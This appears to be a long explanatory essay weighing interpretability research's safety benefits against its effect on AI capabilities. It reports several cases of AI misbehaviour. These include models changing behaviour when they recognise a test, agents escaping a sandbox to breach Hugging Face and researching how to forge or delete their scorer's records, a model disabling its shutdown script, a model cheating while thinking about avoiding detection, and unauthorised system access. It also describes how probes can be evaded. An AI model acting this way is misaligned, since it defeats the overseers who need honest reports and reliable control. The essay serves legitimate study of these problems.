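# Does interpretability research help AI safety more than it speeds up AI capabilities?

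## What interpretability research is and why its effect on safety is disputed

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI, and their developers mostly cannot explain how they produce their outputs. Funders and researchers usually justify interpretability as safety work, on the grounds that looking inside a system gives people a better chance of finding dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. Since at least 2019, some of the people closest to the field have worried that the same knowledge could help developers build more powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to make them safe.

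The ignorance comes from how developers make these systems. An ordinary program does something because a programmer wrote an instruction for it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. Training starts with more or less random values for these numbers. A computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, slightly adjusts every number in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. A language model learns grammar, geography and arithmetic this way, without anyone writing code for them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the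 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape that grows.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers can record every number that a network computes between input and output, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that represents a recognisable concept. In image-recognition networks, researchers found single neurons (the network's smallest computing units) that responded to cars, and others that responded to wheels. In language models, however, Anthropic's researchers found that most of the neurons they examined responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. They attributed this to concepts sharing neurons, which allows a network to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

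Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the mixed concepts. This is a second network that reconstructs the first network's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. That restriction makes each feature more likely to have a single meaning. One feature Amodei describes represents "genres of music that express discontent". The method found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

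Features that act on one another in steps form a circuit. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to reverse-engineer such computations.

Probes are a simpler method. To find out whether a network keeps track of sentence length, a researcher records its activity on many sentences, trains a small classifier to guess the length from that activity alone, and tests the classifier on new sentences. Accurate guesses show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Steering gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researcher changes the internal activity and observes how the behaviour changes. When Anthropic turned up a model's feature for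 the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Where safety ends and capabilities begin

Capabilities are what AI systems can do in general, and the word also covers research that makes them able to do more. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use it for things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Capability spillover, which they call a "capabilities externality", is a gain in capabilities that occurs as a side effect of safety research. They don't treat such gains as bad in themselves, since a more capable model avoids some accidents, though it can also do more damage when it fails or is misused. They ask that safety research make differential progress, meaning that it improves safety relative to capabilities. A method clearly qualifies if it raises a safety score without changing general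 ability, but one that raises both may have done no more for safety than ordinary development would have.

Spillover matters only to the extent that it would not have happened anyway. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the questions of how much effort will go into using a new technique for capabilities, and how the results compare with a world in which its discoverer never published. The difference between those two worlds is the work's counterfactual effect. If another laboratory would have found the same technique a month later, the paper brought that technique forward by a month, and AI progress as a whole by much less.

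The net sign of a line of research is whether it lowers or raises the risk from AI overall. Differential progress doesn't guarantee lower risk. A discovery can in principle help safety more than capabilities and still raise the risk, if developers use it to improve capabilities years before anyone applies it to safety.

These definitions can be hard to apply to particular cases. Suppose researchers use an interpretability tool to find out why a language model keeps giving the wrong year for a treaty. The tool might show that the model never learned the right year. The remedy is then better training data, which makes the model more accurate, something every AI company already wants. Or the model's internal activity might point weakly to several years even though its answer sounds certain. That is a failure of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Or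 the right year might be present in the internal activity, but the model gives a different one because the user seemed to expect it. That is a failure of honesty, and fixing it is about as close to pure safety work as this subject gets. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness along the same lines and advise safety researchers to leave accuracy to others.

Safety benchmarks differ in how closely they track general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models one capabilities score, based on a dozen standard tests, and compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with the capabilities score. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA behaved like another capability test. One measure of calibration error had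 only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, and a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, also showed little connection with capabilities. These figures compare whole models, so a tool that raised one model's TruthfulQA score and nothing else would still count as differential progress. But nobody knows before running an interpretability tool whether a model's fault is dishonesty or missing knowledge, so releasing the tool to catch dishonest models also gives every developer a way to find gaps in a model's knowledge.

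### The two positions

On one view, improving a system is mostly a matter of understanding it. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post by the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, wanted tools that would let a person work out the method a game-playing network uses and rewrite it by hand as ordinary code. The commenter expected any such tool to bring large capability gains too, because the ability to direct a network and the ability to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to understanding. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not have one branch for reactors and another for bombs. On this view, the lack of capability gains so far is not reassuring, because it only reflects how weak the tools still are. Better understanding might also lead businesses to adopt AI sooner. Amodei notes that some financial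 and safety-critical businesses avoid AI because nobody can set limits on its errors, and that lenders cannot legally use it for mortgage assessments where they must explain their decisions.

The opposing view is that interpretability research probably does little to speed up capabilities, because AI has improved mostly through scale (more computing power and more data) and trial and error. In a comment on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), one reader recalled only two papers that had used interpretability to improve language models, both from the same laboratory. Most other advances, apart from scale, seemed to come from people tinkering with designs and keeping whatever scored better. Improving training is hard, and many people already work on it directly, so research with a different aim should rarely help them. But the same commenter passed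 on a worry that tinkering will become more expensive as models do, and that researchers who can't afford as many experiments may turn to interpretability for ideas.

Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and both sides of the dispute cite this imbalance. Those who favor publishing conclude that it helps interpretability more, relative to the field's size. Critics conclude that most people who use a published finding will do so to build stronger models.

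The dispute is about four ways that understanding AI might make it stronger or more widely used. Engineers who know why a network works might design a better one. Developers might use interpretability tools during training to choose what a model learns, as the startup Goodfire proposes in *On optimism for interpretability*, which describes moving to "intentionally designed systems". AI systems might use the knowledge to improve their successors. Customers or regulators might accept AI earlier because someone can explain it. A person can think one of these routes is dangerous and another negligible, which is partly why the two sides often argue about different things.

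### From Olah's bet to Goodfire's price

In 2019 Chris Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which was developing ways to audit neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written by another researcher after much discussion with him, explains his reasoning (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks). Auditing came first among the benefits he expected. Developers would inspect what a model had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, they would discard it and try again. His team practised with a game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague has to find the change using only interpretability tools.

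The next idea was deliberate design, in which engineers plan a model from an understanding of the last one instead of trying things until a score goes up. Olah hoped this would also make the profession less willing to accept models built without that understanding, just as people who have seen structural analysis would object to a bridge built without it. He thought people could also give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, though the model might then learn to look right under inspection. The last idea was "microscope AI", in which people would train a model on data, never let it act in the world, and read out what it had learned. Olah doubted that this could compete with systems that act.

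All of it depended on his belief that very strong interpretability is possible, which he said many others in AI safety did not share. He imagined translating a network into code that people could read, even if the code was as long as an operating system's. Better image models seemed to him to have clearer concepts. He guessed that this would continue up to about human level, after which the concepts would stay clear but become alien.

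According to the account, such work "probably does" speed up capabilities, but Olah was willing to bet on the benefits. His argument compares deliberate design with automated search, in which computers try out many network designs and keep the best. If deliberate design works better, capabilities speed up, but the field also adopts a way of working that Olah expected to help safety a good deal. If automated search works better, there is no speed-up, and interpretability is still useful for auditing. This is a good argument about design, but it applies less well to the other routes, since a company could use interpretability to train models faster, or to reassure customers, without designing anything more carefully.

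The worry became more concrete in December 2022, when a paper on H3 credited Anthropic's research on induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in a text. H3 is a language-model design that handles long texts with less computation than the standard one. During 2023, Soares warned that successful interpretability research might have to be kept private, and Hobbhahn and Chan proposed showing the riskiest findings to a small trusted circle first. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) listed possible harm among the reasons to doubt the field. One participant in the discussion of H3 under *Interpretability externalities case study* called the field "net-bad". Others replied that earlier designs of this kind had not influenced the strongest models, and that people who are pessimistic about what mechanistic work can do for safety should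 also be pessimistic about what it can do for capabilities. A commenter on Soares's post accepted that the research would speed up AI but welcomed it anyway. The commenter argued that tools improve through wide use, and that a world where AI is six months further along and everyone can look inside their models is better than a slower one without the tools.

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* described talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, a company that Anthropic had backed. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire among four outside groups that would evaluate its models'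 alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A safety problem prompted the talks, so the price is some evidence that a leading developer wants interpretability tools for diagnosis, but it doesn't show how an owner would use them afterwards. Amodei writes that Anthropic will apply interpretability commercially to gain an advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, and he tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability too.

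The safety benefit of interpretability research is also still uncertain. Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

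## What interpretability has contributed to safety so far

The size of interpretability's benefit to safety matters as much as the size of any harm from speeding up capabilities. If the research did nothing for safety, even a slight speedup would make it harmful overall. Researchers hope to use interpretability to lower risk by auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, tracing the causes of bad behaviour, and predicting what training will do. A fair test compares it with easier methods that don't look inside the model, such as asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning. If a company could have caught a fault with those methods, the interpretability tool added little.

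### Auditing before release

The best-known success came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In 100 simulated scenarios designed to elicit harmful actions, the model took none. But in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test, so the result might have shown only how the model behaves when it suspects one.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the researchers next looked for directions in the model's internal activity, meaning patterns they could add or subtract, that might represent awareness of being tested. Some were simply the difference between the model's activity on a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and on one announcing a real scenario. When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some of them the harmful actions came back. The rate of harmful actions was between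 0 and 5% in most settings and peaked at 8 to 9%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so it is unlikely that the steering had merely damaged the model.

Anthropic interpreted this mildly. Its previous model had misbehaved about 11% of the time, more than the steered model at its worst, and the company thought that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its principles. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, were harsher. They wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had chosen the most ethical action in order to pass, and that the tests had been measuring its awareness of being tested. Nobody steers the model this way in real use, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often it misbehaves there. Still, interpretability researchers partly repaired a standard behavioural test that had stopped working on a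 commercial model.

In 2026 Anthropic built a tool that describes a language model's internal activity in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method, which uses three copies of the model. The first is the model under study and stays unchanged. The second receives a piece of the first copy's internal activity and writes a description of it. The third receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activity. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being faithful or easy to understand, but they found that the descriptions grew more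 informative as training went on.

Anthropic used the tool to look for test awareness that its models did not put in writing. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 16% of cases, though Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The last figure shows that the tool does not find test awareness everywhere, but some of the gap may arise because benchmark problems look quite different from everyday chats.

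In a stricter test with a known right answer, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor then had to identify the single motive behind them. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. Earlier tools had succeeded in this test only by leading the auditor to the training data that implanted the motive, but here the auditor had no access to that data. The restriction matters because a real fault may come from very rare data, or from no particular data. Anthropic calls the test a toy model of misalignment. Even with the new tool, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, although the test was easy in one respect, since Anthropic had planted a motive to find.

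### Monitoring models in use

Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, is an alternative to interpretability that takes fewer resources. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

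Interpretability seems to have played no part in the investigation either. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

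The same incident shows why reading transcripts may not be enough. The agents believed a scorer would read what they wrote, and they researched how to forge, edit or delete it. METR found successful forgeries, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better ones. A monitor that reads internal activity does not depend on what the agents write.

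Written reasoning may also be getting less useful for monitoring models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, an interpretability method that now looks redundant could become necessary.

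Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind on models in use. They build on tools that translate internal activity into text, and they aim to catch misaligned reasoning that a model never writes down. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The faults Anthropic listed in May help explain this caution. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. False descriptions of the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors like this, which anyone can find by checking the text. The company's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods, but a monitor that has to decide whether to stop an agent in the middle of a task has less time for that. The computation required is another obstacle, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens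 (words or parts of words) for every piece of activity it reads.

Probes take much less compute to run, but an adversary can defeat them. Henry, who builds probes, cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's recall (the share of bad cases it catches) to zero. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which an AI agent would not usually have. It is less clear how well probes work against an agent that knows only that someone is reading its internal activity.

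### Finding the cause of bad behaviour

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. This is useful, though any company would want to fix that fault for commercial reasons. Another case bears more directly on safety. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the autoencoders' descriptions of its internal activity included thoughts about how to avoid detection. Such descriptions help researchers distinguish a model that is hiding something from one that has misunderstood its task.

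Researchers can sometimes make the same distinction with a much simpler method. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind studied a test in which a model solves maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that it will be shut down before it has finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not go on to use an interpretability tool, since applying one to a model of that size would have been expensive.

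Researchers are now also investigating real incidents, where an explanation is harder to score than in an auditing game because there is no deliberately planted flaw to check it against. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The company blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey's team worked on these investigations, which often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted.

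### Predicting what training will do

Of these uses, forecasting how training will shape a model's alignment has the least evidence behind it. Lindsey names it as a need for developers, and Barez and colleagues include it among the safety uses of studying how networks change during training. Anthropic did something related when it traced odd behaviour in Opus 4.6 back to the data behind it. But that kind of tracing starts from a fault somebody has already noticed, and a forecast has to be made before the fault appears. Forecasting would also have to work better than the obvious alternative of training a small model on the same data and seeing what it does.

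Supporters of interpretability often cite induction heads as an example of its predictive value, because these components appear at about the time a model abruptly gets better at copying patterns. In a 2023 critique of the field, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that ordinary measurements had revealed the jump, and that interpretability explained it afterwards. Researchers also observed grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule, before they looked inside the network to explain it.

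### Why two laboratories changed course

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any of a model's internal activity into a readable list of concepts. That would have made most other interpretability work easier. The usual measure of success was how closely the autoencoder's reconstruction matched the original activity. The team improved that score but could not tell how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

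Results on practical tasks were clearer, and many were discouraging. The researchers had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering. They did help people discover things they had not thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. But Nanda and colleagues concluded that once researchers knew what they were looking for, building a dataset to study it worked better. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the results did not justify the field's investment.

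In December 2025 the team announced a wider change, called pragmatic interpretability. It gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering a network. It now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task on current models to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals. Even exploratory work has to show promising early results, ideally within two weeks. The stand-in tasks can also mislead. The team notes that a lie detector might score perfectly on models that openly write about lying and still miss strategic deception.

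Anthropic's team, long the leading advocate of full reverse-engineering, announced a similar shift a year later. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. The team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the urgency to the recent incidents and the decline of written reasoning. The team still does some basic science, including work on how models think and generalise. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words and can reveal reasoning absent from its output.

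Some researchers think the field now judges its own work poorly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that need far fewer resources, so projects survive if they beat a benchmark, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards. It counts natural language autoencoders as a failure on both measures, because nobody can trace which part of the internal activity produced a given description, and the description may be invented. The auditing results count against the criticism of performance, since the tool found the hidden motive more often than competing methods did.

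### Segerie's case and the problem of foresight

Segerie's broader claim was that for almost any safety goal, people would probably do better without interpretability. He especially doubted that it could help catch deceptive AI. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the seventh and eighth would help against deception, and Segerie judged that the field had reached the second. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptive model might behave well around overseers and start seeking power only when an opportunity came up, so there would be no plan to find beforehand.

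Segerie thought that listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones would not work either. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. Worrying abilities, such as hacking or manipulating users, arise from many harmless parts working together. He also thought the explanations took too much work for what they covered. One celebrated analysis explained why GPT-2 Small, a very weak language model, gives the name "Mary" a higher probability than "John" at a single point in a sentence, but not why those two names were candidates at all.

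Much of this has held up, and both laboratories have moved away from the programme he attacked. He also expected that if DeepMind ever discovered deception in a language model, it would more likely be through ordinary prompting than through interpretability alone. The shutdown investigation fits this, but the Sonnet 4.5 case fits it less well. The model scored perfectly on ordinary prompted tests, and steering revealed a problem they had missed, although Segerie had doubted whether steering counted as interpretability or offered much more than clever prompting.

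A different objection is that nobody can judge basic research this way. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised it in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but it applies equally to Segerie, who asked how each proposed benefit would come about. Ngo doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and thinks that demanding a plan for useful results within ten years drives people away from important discoveries. DeepMind's team accepted that this might be true and said that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it expects too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it.

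Another commenter asked whether this kind of curiosity had driven AI progress for most of its history. This is a serious problem for Ngo's argument as a defence of interpretability, because if nobody can foresee how a discovery will affect safety, its effect on capabilities is just as unpredictable. Unpredictability is a reason to expect large effects, but not a reason to expect them to help safety more than capabilities.

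### Nanda on deceptive AI

Neel Nanda, who helped found mechanistic interpretability and works on it at DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. He once believed that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a clever deceptive AI can say whatever its developers want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its internal activity. He now thinks people who make this argument take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but overlook those of interpretability, whose best tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained even when the model is not trying to hide anything.

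He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Without major breakthroughs, he doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural methods to be that reliable against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A less reliable tool can still be useful if it catches dangers that other tools miss. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning catches 80% of dangerous plans and monitoring its internal activity catches 30%. If their failures are independent, using both reduces the share of plans missed from 20% to 14% (0.2 × 0.7). But the monitor adds nothing if it catches only plans that reading the reasoning already catches.

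Nanda also expects interpretability to help more with the first very powerful systems than with superintelligence, since people should find the earlier systems easier to evaluate and control. Even for those systems, it would probably not be his first choice, because monitoring their written reasoning looks easier. His pessimism is about research done by people. He does not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might achieve, and he thinks they could well arrive before superintelligence.

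## From understanding a network to designing a better one

The deep understanding that Nanda no longer expects researchers to reach might help engineers build stronger networks as well as expose deceptive AI. Amodei recalls that Olah is fond of saying AI systems "are grown more than they are built", and some people in AI safety worry about what happens once someone learns to build them instead.

Their argument starts from the claim that people can understand a trained network in detail. They could then see which parts waste computation and which useful parts are missing, and design a better network than training finds by itself. The gain would be large, because researchers arrived at current designs mostly by guessing and keeping whatever worked. Goodfire argues more generally that understanding the science behind a technology has repeatedly transformed how people build it.

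### Bushnaq's test and Soares's warning

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made a version of the argument in 2023, when Hobbhahn and Chan asked several people whether the field should publish its findings. He thought that aligning AI properly and detecting deception would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C that works about as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The test is hard because the programmer may not use numerical optimisation, which rules out training. The programmer would have to replace the roughly 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in the largest version of GPT-2 with explicit rules for grammar, facts, tone and everything else the model picked up from text.

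Bushnaq expected that this much insight would carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. He saw little sign that current designs are near the limit of what existing hardware and data allow. Nobody has come close to passing the test, so it is a thought experiment, not evidence. But it shows why he could not separate the benefit from the danger.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, expects that if the field ever succeeds enough to make a decisive difference, it will lead to serious capability improvements before it has made anyone safe. Researchers would therefore have to start working in private before those improvements appeared.

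Neither Soares nor Bushnaq wanted interpretability research to stop. Soares considered it some of the best work that many people can do, a step at a time, to improve humanity's chances. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly advance capabilities, and he thought secrecy would slow its growth. He wrote that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the capabilities research that companies do in the open. For interpretability, he favoured a network of people at different organisations who share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up vetting and confidentiality agreements early, because doing it later would take time when they had the least to spare.

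Soares's prediction about timing is hard to test. Audits like the one of Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since helped safety a little without anything like the understanding Bushnaq describes. But Soares was writing about benefits large enough to change the outcome, and no interpretability result has clearly been that large, for safety or for capabilities.

### Whether people can read a network's neurons

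For years, the claim that people can understand networks in detail looked weak because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped establish that view when he studied neurons with Olah. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

Cammarata challenges superposition, the theory that unrelated concepts share neurons because a network has too few. If the theory is right, a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron. Cammarata tested it on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that interpretability researchers studied closely in the field's early years. They had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network with later improvements in network design, without changing its size or training data,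 and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a good test because superposition should be worst in the smallest networks. Instead, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, and a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. He also reexamined an old example in which a network seemed to store a car feature among its dog neurons for later neurons to use. He now finds that no later neuron uses it, and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the theory.

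His evidence on language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion adjustable numbers, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He could not yet explain 2 to 4%. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to both better tools and modern models, and says the results look similar in models with trillions of adjustable numbers.

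Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a neuron branching into related concepts, which he considers much less worrying than mixing arbitrary ones. That may be right, but almost any two concepts have some connection, and a sympathetic reader can usually find it afterwards. For example, he now says that a famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars because they share a V shape.

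Several researchers doubted that the essay changes much, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and that the underlying problems were as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the strongest models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. He also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

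Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. An engineer needs to know how neurons work together as well as what each one responds to, and Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Olah recalled in *The Next Five Hurdles* that he would once have ranked the problem of getting from understandable pieces to the whole model just behind superposition. A count of neurons also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition and neurons that respond to several things as separate ideas, so evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

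Goodfire has since published evidence that is easier to check. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises it. When the company removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An engineer may still be unable to cut those neurons from the design, because a neuron that hardly matters in one passage may matter in the next. Goodfire also found that automated descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. testingthewaters objects that this result depends on which texts the company used. A good explanation should predict what a model does with unfamiliar input, such as nonsense or a newly invented pattern, and should do so better than simply reading the prompt. Designers need such explanations as much as safety researchers do, because a new design puts components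 in conditions that nobody has recorded.

Cammarata's optimism also conflicts with the retreat from full reverse-engineering that DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and Anthropic's team later joined. But Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman's interest doesn't make Cammarata's claim true, but if it is true, a leading laboratory is unlikely to overlook it.

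### Turning trained networks into code

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues have done a small-scale version of what Bushnaq describes, starting from trained networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), they converted small transformers, the type of network behind language models, into short programs. They used a version of RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match a transformer's. A program can combine information from earlier positions in a text and transform the result.

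The method first rewrites the entire network as a program. Every path that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable, so the program is faithful but far too long to read. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it came to 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes whatever makes little difference to the output, and replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations where those work about as well. For the four-layer network, this left three lines, which measure how common each character is and output the most common one. A one-layer network for the same task started at 56 lines and ended with an equivalent program.

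These networks had one to four layers, compared with 12 in the smallest GPT-2, and each learned a single task, such as sorting numbers, copying a string or checking brackets. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a program as a success if it matched the network's output on at least 90% of inputs. Some networks handled the longer inputs on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method worked on all eight. Some also handled longer inputs for 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow strict rules), and the method worked on nine of those. It failed wherever the network had not learned to handle longer inputs.

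These results don't show that a designer can do better than training. The researchers scored each program on how well it imitated its network, including the network's mistakes, and did not try to improve on the original. Many of the programs also confirmed algorithms that people had already proposed. For example, the program for copying a string was an induction head. Any programmer could also write a good sorting program without studying a network.

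The experiments contain a small example of waste. Three of the networks checked nested brackets, with limits of two, four and 12 levels. The four-level network compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other networks gave opening and closing brackets different weights, which led to a more complicated version of the same algorithm. Someone who had read all three programs could replace the complicated ones with simpler versions.

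For a designer, though, the method's failures outweigh its successes. It could read networks that had found a neat, general solution, but not the ones that had failed to, which an engineer would most want to fix. InceptionV1 followed a similar pattern, since its late layers were hardest to understand while the design had faults. Engineers made those layers readable as a side effect of changes meant to help deep networks learn. In Cammarata's own leading example, then, better design came before understanding. An engineer might still take an unreadable layer as a sign that something is wrong with a design, but would not learn from it how to fix the problem.

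Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data is so varied. They think it plausible that models contain smaller readable programs for particular tasks, and see the induction heads in real language models as a hint of this. A few such programs would fall far short of passing Bushnaq's test, but they might give an engineer an idea for designing a better network.

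### How far current designs are from the limit

Bushnaq expects large gains because researchers found current designs mostly by guesswork. This is weak evidence, because guessing can get close to the best possible design if enough people do it and keep what works, and AI companies have run an enormous number of experiments.

The history of steam engines suggests what stronger evidence would look like. Engineers improved them by trial and error for about a century before Sadi Carnot began to develop a theory of their limits in 1824. That theory eventually gave the maximum efficiency of any engine running between two temperatures, so engineers could calculate how far a real engine fell short. Nobody has a comparable figure for language, such as the least computing power any system would need to predict text as well as GPT-2 does.

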